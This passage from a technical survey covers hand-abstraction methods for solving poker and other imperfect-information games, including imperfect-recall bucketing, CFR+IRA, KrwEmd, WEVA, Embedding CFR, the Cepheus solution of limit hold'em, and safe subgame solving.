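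The CFR figures are misleading because they include losses caused by training against an opponent with the same buckets. CFR-BR found strategies in those two abstractions that lose only 65 and 84 mbb/g, so about 200 of the 282 mbb/g came from the way CFR chose its strategy. Losses of that size can easily hide the 19 mbb/g difference between the abstractions. Matches have a different weakness, since they show only how a strategy does against the other programs in the pool, none of which was trying to exploit it.

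The rank correlation between the twelve strategies' winnings and their exploitability is about 0.85 for CFR-BR, where 1 would mean the same order, and the top three are identical. For the exploitability of the CFR strategies, the correlation is about zero. The abstraction with the least exploitable CFR strategy, which used earth mover's distance with percentile buckets and perfect recall, finished eighth in the matches.

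CFR-BR may miss the best strategy for a player who forgets, so the 64.8 is an upper limit, and the case for forgetting is a little stronger than it appears from the table.

### Forgetting alone does not help

The player in this comparison forgot old buckets and also got many more buckets in the early rounds. To separate the two effects, Johanson and colleagues used a third abstraction, in which the player forgets but has 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 buckets in the four rounds, the same numbers as the player who remembers. All three abstractions used earth mover's distance and opponent groups.

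| Player | Buckets per round | Exploitability under CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| remembers | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 84.0 |
| forgets | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 89.8 |
| forgets | 169, 9,000, 9,000, 9,000 | 64.8 |

Without the extra early buckets, forgetting made the result slightly worse. The gain came from shifting computer memory to the earlier rounds, which is possible only if the player forgets.

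Under CFR-BR, percentile buckets were the only feature set for which trading memory of earlier rounds for finer buckets failed. On the river, these buckets sort hands only by current strength. A player who remembers ten buckets per round can still tell whether a weak river hand was once a strong hand or a draw that missed, whereas forgetting leaves only the hand's current strength, measured in 9,000 grades. The added precision was probably worth less than the lost history.

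Johanson and colleagues repeated the CFR-BR test at five sizes, from 5 to 12 new buckets per round for players who remember, and from 570 to 18,630 buckets per later round for players who forget. The abstraction that combined forgetting with earth mover's distance and opponent groups was the least exploitable at every size, and its advantage over percentile buckets grew with the size of the game.

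### What goes wrong in theory

Forgetting removes two guarantees that earlier sections relied on. An equilibrium in behavioral strategies, the kind a program can store, may not exist, and if one does exist, CFR may not find it.

The strategies described so far, which set separate action probabilities at each information state, are called behavioral strategies. With a mixed strategy, the player instead picks a plan for the whole game at random before play begins. Both kinds of strategy can produce the same distributions over outcomes if the player remembers everything, but if the player forgets, a mixed strategy can produce distributions that no behavioral strategy can.

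Suppose player 1 writes heads or tails on a slip of paper, forgets which, and then writes heads or tails on a second slip. Player 2, who has seen neither slip, names heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the two slips match and player 2 has named the other side. Otherwise player 2 wins.

With a mixed strategy, player 1 can choose "heads on both" or "tails on both" with equal probability and win half the time. With a behavioral strategy, player 1 writes heads with probability *p* on the first slip and *q* on the second. The chance of two heads is *pq* and the chance of two tails is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). At least one of these is no more than 1/4, so player 2 can hold player 1 to winning at most a quarter of the time by naming the likelier outcome.

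But whatever probabilities player 2 uses, player 1 can win at least half the time by writing on both slips the side that player 2 names less often. In an equilibrium, player 1 would have to win at least half the time and at most a quarter of the time, so this game has no equilibrium in behavioral strategies.

Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies when a player forgets. But a mixed strategy can be hard to store because it assigns probabilities to complete plans, and Čermák and colleagues point out that the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game. A behavioral strategy needs only one set of probabilities per bucket, and this saving in storage is the reason for merging.

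CFR improves play at each information state separately, which can be a problem when a player forgets earlier information. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The payoff is 2 for going left both times, 1 for going right both times, and 0 otherwise. A player who always goes right has no regret at either choice, because changing only one of them lowers the payoff by 1, even though changing both would raise it by 1. If the player remembered the first choice, the second choice would have a separate information state after going left. CFR would learn to go left there, because it calculates regret as though the player had been trying to reach that state, and the player would then learn that going left first is better.

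Similarly, in poker, a river bucket may hold some hands that started strong and others that started weak. How often the player holds each kind depends on how they bet it in earlier rounds, so the best play on the river depends on the player's own earlier strategy, which in turn depends on the play on the river. Finding an optimal strategy for a player who forgets is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, a result that Kroer and Sandholm credit to Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo. CFR can still be run on such games, and the 2013 results show that its strategies can be strong, but no theorem guarantees that they will be.

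### Games in which forgetting is safe

In die-roll poker, where only the total matters, a player who has rolled a two and a five can safely forget which came first. How often they hold each sequence still depends on how they bet after the first roll, but this does no harm because the best play is the same for both.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues used this idea in 2012 to define a class of games in which CFR works even though players forget. As Kroer and Sandholm describe it, two information states can merge only if their futures match action for action. The payoffs may differ somewhat, but the chance probabilities must be in the same proportion throughout. If every chance probability in a game differed slightly from every other, no two states could merge.

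Kroer and Sandholm's own class, to which their bound described earlier applies, drops the condition on probabilities and counts the differences as an error instead. It still requires the other players to act the same way on the paths to two matched endings, but it constrains the player's own actions only from the merged bucket onwards. The player's earlier actions can therefore differ and be forgotten. Because the opponents act alike on both paths, they cannot change how likely the player is to be in one merged state rather than another. The player's own earlier actions can change these odds, so the proof makes no assumption about them. It requires only that the states in a bucket are similar enough for a good action in one to be nearly as good in the others.

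The result holds for any strategy with low regret in every bucket, and CFR can find such a strategy without solving the game exactly. This matters because, as Kroer and Sandholm note, there is no good algorithm for finding an exact equilibrium when players forget.

The usual poker abstractions belong to neither class, but the conditions for the guarantees may be stricter than practice requires. Lanctot and colleagues ran CFR with forgetful players in die-roll poker, the dice game Bluff, and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. According to Kroer and Sandholm, CFR found strong strategies even in abstractions outside the class that Lanctot and colleagues defined.

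### Returning information to the player

Čermák and colleagues obtain a guarantee in a different way. Their algorithms start with players who forget nearly everything and restore information wherever its absence causes problems. The more efficient algorithm, CFR+IRA, builds on CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero.

1. Put all of a player's information states in one bucket if the player has made the same number of moves and has the same number of legal actions. A designer can supply a better starting abstraction, such as one from an existing poker program.
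2. Run CFR+ on this small game.
3. In each iteration, pick a random sample of the original information states and record their regrets separately.
4. If sampled states in the same bucket favour different actions, split the bucket.
5. Track a second sample over longer periods. If the regret at one of these states falls more slowly than CFR+ guarantees in the full game, take it out of its bucket.

The fourth step is a rule of thumb that speeds up the process, and the fifth provides the guarantee. In the full game, CFR+ reduces the average regret at every information state at a known rate, so if regret falls more slowly, merging must be the cause.

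Čermák and colleagues prove that, with any chosen probability below 1, the strategies approach an equilibrium of the original game. After *T* iterations, the bound on average regret is proportional to 1/∛*T*, compared with 1/√*T* for CFR+ without merging. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many iterations, rather than four times as many.

Experiments show that CFR+IRA saves memory, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, because in the worst case the algorithm has to rebuild the whole original game one information state at a time. In the most favourable case, CFR+IRA reached the desired precision with a game containing 0.9% of the original information states. Across a varied set of games, it needed at least ten times less memory than two alternatives, and the share it needed seemed to fall as the games grew.

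The algorithm saves memory but not time, because each iteration still goes through the whole game tree. This is practical for games of moderate size. In hold'em, one reason programs usually merge hands is to have fewer situations to visit.

### What river hands look like without their history

A poker program that models players as forgetting earlier information has to group river hands by what it can calculate from the present cards. Fu and colleagues asked how many hands such a program could tell apart with unlimited computer memory. They define an algorithm's resolution bound as an abstraction that makes every distinction the algorithm could make under any settings, so the algorithm can never separate two hands that share a bucket in that abstraction. Finding the bound does not require solving a game, whereas other ways of rating an abstraction usually do.

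In Leduc hold'em, such a program also cannot tell a jack with a public queen apart from a queen with a public jack, since each ties with one of the opponent's four possible cards and loses to the other three. The program remembers the betting, which gives evidence about the opponent's card, but it can't use that evidence properly because it has forgotten which of the two hands it holds. Remembering whether the player started with a jack or a queen would be enough to separate them. Fu and colleagues tabulate all nine combinations of private and public rank, and sorting them by the chances of winning, tying and losing leaves only three groups.

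Fu and colleagues did the same calculation for hold'em. On the river, they grouped hands with identical chances of winning, tying and losing. On the turn, they grouped hands with identical chances of reaching each river group, and they continued this way back to the first round. They call this potential-aware outcome isomorphism, and they prove that it is a resolution bound for clustering by average strength and for Ganzfried and Sandholm's method, which combines looking ahead with earth mover's distance.

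A second set of groups, full-recall outcome isomorphism, puts two hands together only if they also shared a group in every earlier round. The table compares the number of groups in each set with the number of hands left after merging only those that differ by swapping suits.

| Round | Merging suits only | Groups without history | Groups with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the flop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
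| flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| river | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

Players learn more as a hand goes on, so the number of different situations should rise in every round. When the program forgets earlier rounds, the number it distinguishes falls by a factor of more than a hundred between the turn and the river. This happens because the program describes a hand by what may still happen, and on the river no cards remain to be dealt. The program can use 45,540 combinations of river card and opposing hand to distinguish one turn hand from another, but only 990 opposing hands to distinguish river hands. Remembering just the turn group raises the number of river groups from 20,687 to almost 40 million.

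Johanson and colleagues describe a million river buckets as a large abstraction, which is about 48 times as many as these methods could fill.

A resolution bound limits the distinctions a program can make, which limits how well it plays only indirectly. The refinement theorem in the previous section does not cover players who forget, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a finer bound does not guarantee better play. They treat a coarse bound as a warning that the method has a flaw.

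Numeral211 hold'em, a game devised to test whether the missing distinctions matter, is small enough to measure exactly. It uses a 40-card deck without jacks, queens or kings. Each player gets two private cards, two public cards follow one at a time, and the best three-card hand wins. In the last round there are 3,957 groups without history, 51,228 with full history and 62,020 when the program merges only suits. Strategies that used the full-history groups were almost as hard to exploit as those that merged only suits, while those that used the groups without history were much easier to exploit.

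That comparison does not isolate the value of history, because the version with history also had thirteen times as many groups in the last round. Full-recall outcome isomorphism gives no way to reduce the number of groups to fit a budget, since it groups only exact matches and the labels contain no information about which groups are similar.

### Keeping some history at the same cost

*KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a version that can limit the number of groups to fit a budget. For each round so far, it records the player's chances of losing, tying and winning at the showdown, as they stood in that round. A river hand in two-player hold'em therefore has twelve numbers, three for each of the four rounds. Grouping hands by the exact numbers would produce 577 million river groups, about 90% as many as the full-history method.

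The numbers can be compared, so the program can cluster hands by k-means. The distance between two hands is

*w*₀*d*₀ + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *d*₀ is the earth mover's distance between their chances now, *d*₁ is the distance one round earlier, and so on. Turning a loss into a tie or a tie into a win counts as one step, and turning a loss into a win counts as two. The weights *w* set how much each round matters.

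For example, a jack with a public queen and a queen with a public jack both have a 75% chance of losing and a 25% chance of tying, so *d*₀ is zero. Before the public card, a jack loses 60% of the time, ties 20% and wins 20%, while a queen loses 40%, ties 20% and wins 40%. Moving 20% of the probability two steps, from losing to winning, turns the jack's chances into the queen's, so *d*₁ is 0.4. With weights of 5 for the present and 3 for the previous round, the hands are 1.2 apart. A jack with a public queen and a queen with a public king are 6.2 apart, because their present chances differ as well. A program that must merge some of these hands will still merge the first pair before the second, but with enough buckets it can keep all of them apart.

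Players still forget in the technical sense, because hands from different earlier buckets can end up in the same later bucket. But earlier information now influences which hands the program merges.

Fu and colleagues tested KrwEmd in Numeral211 hold'em with the same number of buckets as the groups without history, including 3,957 in the last round. KrwEmd produced less exploitable strategies than those groups, even with the worst of its four sets of weights, which emphasized the first round most. In a second test, where every method had 100, 225 and 396 buckets in the three rounds, KrwEmd beat both clustering by average strength and Ganzfried and Sandholm's method with all four sets of weights. The best set was 16 for the present round, 4 for the previous round and 1 for the round before that, so keeping a little history helped, but the present hand mattered most.

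The rankings were the same whether one player or both used buckets, so an abstraction pathology is unlikely to have produced the result. The clustering took about 341 seconds, compared with 11 for average strength and 1,428 for Ganzfried and Sandholm's method, which Fu and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds because it had not converged.

These tests are fairer than the earlier comparison because the memory was equal. But they used a game with 62,020 kinds of hand in its last round. Full hold'em has about 39,000 times as many, and Fu and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that the gain will carry over to it. They also did not compare KrwEmd with opponent groups, the river feature in the strongest program of 2013. That feature separates the two Leduc hands without any history, because the player with the jack ties against jacks and the player with the queen loses to them. In the 2013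 study, switching the river from percentile buckets to opponent groups cut exploitability under CFR-BR by 10 to 16 mbb/g for players who forgot and by at most 7 for players who remembered. A better description of the present hand may therefore provide some of the information that a program would otherwise get from history.

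## Can a program find the right distinctions without expert features?

Automatic methods face the same circular problem as an expert who picks attributes by hand. A designer needs the game's solution to know which information states to merge, but has to merge them to find the solution. The features described so far avoid this problem by using something easier to calculate, nearly always the chance of winning. That works in poker because the cards decide who wins at a showdown. It helps less in games that have no single measure of strength or that no expert has studied.

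### Solving, merging and solving again

Designers can also repeat the cycle of abstracting and solving. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) describes earlier work on hold'em in which people solved one abstraction, used the solution to regroup the starting hands, and solved again. They went through this cycle twice, and the solver had to start from scratch each time.

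Brown and Sandholm's method changes the abstraction while the solver is running. It adds betting actions rather than splitting buckets, but the same reasoning applies to both. In CFR, the total regret at an information state in the small game grows no faster than the square root of the number of iterations. The regret for a good bet that the small game leaves out grows in proportion to the number of iterations, so an important omission eventually stands out. The program then adds the bet, works out how play after it might have gone in earlier iterations, and gives those iterations less weight if the addition brings too much regret.

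They tested this on a version of Leduc hold'em in which players could bet any amount from 1% to 100% of the pot. With a slightly strict rule for adding bets, the growing abstraction was less exploitable at every stage than fixed ones with two, three or five bet sizes. Because the program measures regret in the full game, it eventually repairs any weakness that an abstraction pathology introduces.

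The CFR+IRA algorithm in the previous section does the same for information states, splitting a bucket when different actions are better for different members. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) also presents an algorithm based on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the other's average strategy. Both algorithms need repeated access to the full game for as long as they run.

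### Values from a rough solution

In May 2026, Li and Huang published Warm-up Expected Value-based Abstraction (WEVA), a method that visits the full game only briefly. It groups hands by expected value, which is the average amount a hand earns from some point in the game onwards under the current strategies. The method has five steps.

1. Run a few iterations of CFR on the game with nothing merged. Li and Huang tried 10, 50 and 500.
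2. For every hand, calculate the expected value at every decision in the game, including the opponent's decisions.
3. Multiply each value by a weight that shrinks with depth: 5 for the first decision, 1 for decisions one move later, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and so on.
4. Treat each hand's weighted values as a point in space, and sort the points into buckets with k-means.
5. Solve the merged game with CFR. Li and Huang ran 2,000 iterations.

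Each hand keeps the same bucket from the first decision to the last.

As an example from Kuhn poker of what the program records, the table gives player 1's expected value, in chips, for each card when both players follow the equilibrium described earlier.

| Player 1's card | At the start | After passing | After betting | Facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| queen | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1 |
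| king | 7/6 | 7/6 | 7/6 | 2 |

With Li and Huang's weights, the distance is 3.4 between the jack and the queen and 8.0 between the queen and the king, so a program with two buckets would merge the jack and the queen. As an earlier section showed, merging the queen and the king would lose just as much, so the program's choice is no worse here.

The last column shows why one value is not enough. When a player faces a bet, the jack and the queen are both worth −1, but a good player always folds the jack and sometimes calls with the queen. A program that compared the hands' values only at that decision would treat them as the same.

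### Why ten iterations can be enough

Li and Huang ranked the hands by value after 10 iterations and again after 50,000. The rank correlation between the two orders was above 0.996 in all three test games, although the strategies after 10 iterations were still far from equilibrium.

They report this as an observation, without proof, but a possible reason can be seen with the queen in Kuhn poker. Against an opponent who bluffs at the equilibrium rate, a queen facing a bet is worth −1 whether the player calls or folds. CFR may need many iterations to settle how often to call, while the queen's value hardly changes. Much of the slow work in solving a game is choosing between actions like these, which are nearly equal in value.

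A short warm-up is also cheap. The cost of an iteration is roughly proportional to the number of hands or buckets, so the warm-up adds

*W* × *N* / (*T* × *K*)

to the cost of solving the merged game, where *W* is the number of warm-up iterations, *N* the number of hands, *T* the number of iterations on the merged game and *K* the number of buckets. On the river in hold'em there are 1,081 possible hands. With 10 warm-up iterations and 200 buckets, the extra cost is 10 × 1,081 / (2,000 × 200), or 2.7%.

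### Three test games

The first game is the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. In the second, each player gets two private cards, but there are two sets of five public cards, and the winner on each set takes half the pot. In the third, each player has one of 500 abstract hands, and the computer randomly picks a payoff of +1 or −1 for every pair of hands at every ending. A hand that wins after one sequence of bets may lose after another, so no expert could rank the hands by strength.

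The table shows exploitability averaged over both players and ten random versions of each game. The unit is 1% of the pot in the first two games and 0.01 in the third. "Rank" means sorting hands by a single ranking of strength.

| Game | Buckets | Chance of winning | Rank | WEVA, 10 iterations | WEVA, 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold'em | 20 | 0.531 | 0.541 | 0.484 | 0.502 |
| hold'em | 50 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
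| hold'em | 200 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| two boards | 20 | 0.983 | 7.261 | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| two boards | 50 | 0.564 | 5.561 | 0.190 | 0.169 |
| two boards | 200 | 0.181 | 1.698 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| random payoffs | 20 | 3.100 | – | 2.284 | 2.417 |
| random payoffs | 50 | 2.785 | – | 1.381 | 1.440 |
| random payoffs | 200 | 1.685 | – | 0.288 | 0.284 |

The gain is smallest in ordinary hold'em, where the chance of winning already captures most of what matters. With 20 buckets, the difference between WEVA and the chance of winning is smaller than the sum of their margins of error.

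With two boards, rank fails badly. Li and Huang explain that one ordering cannot describe a hand that is strong on one board and weak on the other. That cannot be the whole reason, because the chance of winning is also a single number and does far better. They also tried a feature designed for this game, the hand's rank on each board separately. With 50 buckets, its exploitability was 0.272, about half that of the chance of winning, but WEVA still did better.

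The values at later decisions account for most of WEVA's advantage. A version that used only the value at the first decision did about as well as bucketing by the chance of winning in hold'em with 20 or 50 buckets, and worse with 200. It also did worse in the random game with 20 buckets, where its exploitability was 4.363.

Ten warm-up iterations were not always enough. In hold'em with 200 buckets, WEVA had an exploitability of 0.202 after ten iterations, against 0.189 for grouping hands by their chance of winning. Li and Huang got the same result with a different variant of CFR (0.209 against 0.194). A rank correlation of 0.996 among 1,081 hands still allows a typical error of about 28 places, which is half the width of a bucket when there are 20 buckets but five buckets when there are 200. With 50 warm-up iterations, WEVA again had the lower exploitability, at 0.171.

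Longer warm-ups take much more computation. The best hold'em result with 50 buckets, 0.244, took 500 warm-up iterations, which required 5.4 times as much computation as solving the merged game. The same total computation would allow about 590 iterations of CFR on the unmerged game, but Li and Huang's tables do not include that comparison. With 10 warm-up iterations, the extra computation is only 11%, and exploitability is still 16% lower than with buckets based on the chance of winning.

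### The ace of hearts

Li and Huang illustrate the gain in hold'em with a hand that is weak but good for bluffing. The public cards are the seven, nine and queen of hearts, the three of diamonds and the king of clubs. A player holds the ace of hearts and the two of spades, and so has only ace high. But the opponent cannot have the best possible hand, a flush with the ace of hearts, because the player holds that ace. Poker players call such a card a blocker.

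If the player had the ace of clubs instead, the opponent could have any of 45 flushes, nine of them with the ace of hearts. When the player has the ace of hearts, only 36 flushes remain and none is the best possible hand, so an opponent who calls a very large bet only with the best hand would never call.

Swapping the ace of hearts for the ace of clubs lowers the chance of winning against a random opposing hand by only about 0.2 percentage points, so percentile buckets would almost certainly put the two hands together. The difference between them shows up after a large bet, as with the three of spades in the example of Claudico's bluff. WEVA records the expected value at that point, so it can separate the hands.

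### Where WEVA cannot be used

The warm-up runs on the full game, which has to fit in memory. WEVA saves time but not memory, and most earlier poker programs merged hands because they lacked memory. WEVA cannot handle the whole of no-limit hold'em. In *Abstraction Agent* (September 2026), Li and Huang call it infeasible even for hold'em situations with one card to come.

The method also requires that each player's private information stays fixed from the start and that a program can list every possibility. This rules out Mahjong, where players keep drawing tiles, and dark chess, where a player sees only part of the board and there are too many possible hidden positions to list. Hold'em qualifies on the river because no more cards will come.

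The tests therefore cover games with at most 1,081 hands per player, where merging is least necessary. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) uses only lossless merging in its experiments and reserves lossy merging for games like Omaha, a form of poker with four private cards and 270,725 possible hands. Li and Huang list Omaha as a future test and propose running WEVA during play on the rest of the game, so that each new situation gets its own buckets. A designer still chooses the depth weights by hand, but they do not depend on knowledge of poker.

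### Predicting values with a neural network

When the full game is too large for a warm-up, a neural network can predict the values instead. Li and Huang (2025), in *Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, did this for no-limit hold'em a year before WEVA. They approximately solved many randomly chosen situations with a copy of DeepStack, the no-limit program described earlier, and recorded each hand's expected value. Then they trained ten networks, each on at least 10 billion examples, to predict the value from the hand, the public cards and the betting.

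During play, the program predicts every hand's value at each point in the next part of the game. It gives less weight to distant points and to those with large pots, and clusters the hands with k-means. This takes less than a second. The program also uses the networks to discard bad actions before solving. It drops an action if the highest of its ten predictions is clearly below the lowest prediction for another action.

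Training the networks took four days, but it relied on the copy of DeepStack, which had taken 70 days. WEVA needs no training and calculates the values for the exact current situation instead of estimating them.

Li and Huang tested versions with 30 buckets, 169 buckets and no merging, all of which discarded bad actions in the same way. They played each against the copy of DeepStack and limited how many information states the solver could visit. The table gives winnings in mbb/g.

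| Visits to information states | No merging | 169 buckets | 30 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 844 ± 26 | 930 ± 23 | 865 ± 29 |
| 100 million | 202 ± 31 | 125 ± 27 | not tested |

Merging hands helped only when computation was limited. With ten times as many visits, the solver did better keeping every hand separate. Exploitability on the river followed the same pattern. The experiment shows when merging by value is worthwhile, but not whether value is a better feature than hand strength, because no version used hand strength.

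### Learning buckets from self-play

A program can also learn which states to merge while it learns to play. In *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček and Lisý (2025) trained networks on complete games of self-play. One part learns a strategy, another learns to merge each player's states into a fixed number of groups in every public situation, and a third learns to predict what follows when players in given groups take given actions. During play, the program uses these predictions to look ahead in the merged game, without needing the rules.

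The designer still has to choose what makes two states similar. Kubíček and Lisý tried grouping states by their legal actions, and by the actions the current strategy favours. The second method is a direct attempt to resolve the circular dependence between buckets and strategy, because the buckets improve as the strategy does.

They tested both in Goofspiel, a game where players secretly bid numbered cards for a series of prizes. In their version, a player learns only who won each prize. The opponent was a program trained by the same strategy-learning method but without looking ahead.

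| Cards per player | Won, grouping by legal actions | Won, grouping by current strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| 13 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| 15 | 80.5% | 61.8% |

Grouping by strategy was better only in the smallest game. Legal actions may do well because, in Goofspiel, they show exactly which cards a player has left. In hold'em they would be useless, because every hand has the same legal actions. The method is also designed for games without chance events, which excludes card games with a random deal. Kubíček and Lisý say that the program should ideally learn the measure of similarity too.

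### Features from a language model

*Abstraction Agent* gets its features from a language model given only a written description of the game. The model proposes several features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, and describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would mean. It then scores every hand on each feature. An ordinary program discards features that barely vary or duplicate another, and clusters the hands into buckets using the rest. The method doesn't calculate chances of winning or run a solver until the buckets are ready.

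Li and Huang tested this with GPT-5.5 in two hold'em situations with one card to come. With 20 buckets, the model's features gave strategies about 28% more exploitable than those from grouping hands by their chance of winning. The strategies were about 22% less exploitable with 50 buckets and about 62% less with 100. As in the 2013 poker results, extra features help only when there are enough buckets to use them. Features from weaker language models did worse than grouping by the chance of winning at both 50 and 100 buckets.

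The expert features still do better if they describe more than average strength. With 50 buckets, clustering by the average and spread of a hand's final strength gave exploitabilities of 0.5% and 2.5% of the pot in the two situations, compared with 1.4% and 4.8% for the language model's features.

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about poker, so it may be repeating what experts wrote. To test this, Li and Huang invented a betting game in which each player secretly has a rover with a certain engine power, grip and favourite terrain. After a round of betting, the game reveals a random terrain, and after a second round the rover that travels farther wins the pot. If the terrain is a rover's favourite, the rover goes ten units farther, which matters more than any other factor.

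The language model's features gave strategies that were 8% less exploitable than grouping by average distance with 5 buckets, and 34% less exploitable with 30 buckets. They roughly matched a grouping by the average and spread of the distance, which Li and Huang calculated from the rules. The model therefore did not need published advice on the game. But a program can easily calculate the exact average distance in this game, so the language model is more useful where such calculations are slow or nobody has written a solver.

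### Graded similarity instead of buckets

The methods above change the features but still put each hand in exactly one bucket. Fu, Liu and colleagues, in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2026), argue that this loses information whatever the features. They compare two hands on the flop. The first is the ace and nine of spades, with the jack and queen of spades and the nine of hearts on the table. The second is the same except that tens replace both nines. Each hand has a pair and needs one more spade for a flush, but the king of spades would give only the second a straight flush. A program with buckets must either play the two hands identically or learn to play each one separately.

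Their algorithm, Embedding CFR, replaces the buckets with a set of "advisors", each of which has its own strategy. Every hand has one weight per advisor, and the weights add up to 1. The player's strategy with a hand is the weighted average of the advisors' strategies. Suppose one advisor's strategy is to bet 80% of the time and another's is to bet 20%. The player then bets 62% of the time with a hand whose weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and 56% with a similar hand whose weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

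The program uses the same weights when it learns. If the player would have earned 2 chips more by betting the first hand, the program adds 1.4 to the first advisor's regret for betting and 0.6 to the second's. What it learns from one hand therefore changes its play of similar hands a lot and its play of dissimilar hands very little. Ordinary buckets are the special case in which each hand has a weight of 1 for a single advisor.

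The program stores regrets and strategies only for the advisors, so 396 advisors need about as much memory as 396 buckets. A neural network calculates each hand's weights when the program needs them. But because each hand's strategy is an average of the advisors' strategies, a hand can never bet more often than the advisor that bets most, or less often than the one that bets least. For example, if a hand has weight on two advisors, the player can always fold it only if both advisors always fold.

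Fu and colleagues tested the algorithm in Numeral211 hold'em, the 40-card game from the previous section, with 225 advisors or buckets in the second round and 396 in the third. After the same number of iterations, Embedding CFR's strategies were clearly less exploitable than those of three clustering methods: average strength, Ganzfried and Sandholm's method, and KrwEmd, which keeps some history. In the long runs in the paper's extended version (2025), the three clustering methods hardly differed, although KrwEmd had done best in the earlier comparison with the same numbers of buckets. How a program uses these features may therefore matter more than which of them it uses.

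The comparison held memory and iterations equal but not computing time. Embedding CFR has to run its network and combine all the advisors for every hand it visits, and each experiment took about 34 days. Embedding CFR also lacks a full proof of convergence. Fu and colleagues show that an advisor's regret tends to fall when every hand follows that advisor alone, but they cannot yet show this when the advisors influence one another.

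Embedding CFR still depends on an expert feature. Its network learns the weights by training to predict the same round-by-round chances that KrwEmd uses, so two hands get similar weights if their strengths developed similarly. On the river, it would probably not separate the ace of hearts from the ace of clubs in Li and Huang's example. A designer could instead train the network to predict expected values, calculated as in WEVA, but neither paper tests this.

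## When can a program avoid merging altogether?

Designers merge information states because they lack memory or time, so a program with enough of both can do without merging. Some programs solve the whole game, while others solve only the part that play has reached or train a neural network that takes the information state directly as input. Only solving the whole game avoids lossy merging completely, and few games that people play are small enough.

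### Solving the whole game

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus, which has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Cepheus merges only hands that differ by a swap of suits, which leaves several hundred times as many information states as in the largest simplified version solved before.

Storing a regret and an average strategy for every action would have taken 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ and found that its current strategy approached equilibrium without averaging, so they stored only the regrets, which halved the total. They also rounded the regrets to whole numbers and ordered them so that they compressed by a factor of about 13. These steps reduce the total to about 10 terabytes, close to the 10.9 the program used. That was still too much for working memory, so the program kept the data on disk.

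CFR+ also shortened the calculation. In ordinary CFR, once an action has built up a large negative total, the program doesn't try it again until later gains cancel the whole total. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the program tries the action again as soon as it proves useful.

Bowling and colleagues split the game into 110,565 parts, one for each combination of the 1,755 kinds of flop and the 63 betting sequences that complete the first two rounds. In each iteration, 199 computers updated these parts and sent the results to another computer, which updated the start of the game. The calculation took 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 processor-core years.

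Cepheus is also a benchmark for earlier programs, all of which merged hands. The table gives their exploitability and average loss to Cepheus, both in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | – |

The 2011 program and the CFR-BR program used the same buckets, so those buckets account for at most 37 of the 106 mbb/g that the 2011 program could lose. Against Cepheus, which plays close to equilibrium and does not adjust to exploit its opponent, both programs lost less than 10 mbb/g.

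The designers of Hyperborean 2009 could use finer buckets because they solved the game in fragments. The program lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 programs did, but its exploitability was almost twice that of Polaris. Cepheus avoided this problem because its 110,565 parts exchanged values in every iteration.

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴⁷ times as many information states as the limit game, so no amount of compression would make this approach work there, and a program can only solve parts of the game.

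### Why a program cannot solve part of a game alone

In chess, a player can choose the best move from the current position alone. In games with hidden information, the best play can depend on parts of the game that the players never reached. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss.

Only player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling earns $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 on average if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 either guesses the side or forfeits. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong or if player 2 forfeits.

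Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Player 1 then earns the same by playing on as by selling, whichever way the coin landed, and averages zero. But if tails were the valuable side to sell, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing part of the game is the same in both cases, so player 2 cannot find the right rate by studying that part alone.

One remedy is to assume that player 1 has followed some strategy computed in advance, but player 1 can exploit this assumption. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving. Suppose the assumed strategy plays on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. When player 1 plays on, the coin is then heads 60% of the time, so player 2's best reply is always to guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, which earns $0.75 on average.

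According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, the method can produce highly exploitable play even when the assumed strategies are optimal. In the equilibrium of Coin Toss, player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails, so player 2 sees an even chance of each. Every guessing strategy then looks equally good to player 2, including always guessing heads, which player 1 can exploit.

### Re-solving with a way out for the opponent

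Safe methods do not trust the opponent to have followed any particular strategy. The basic version, called re-solving, has four steps.

1. Before play, compute a rough strategy for the whole game, usually with buckets. Brown and Sandholm call this the blueprint.
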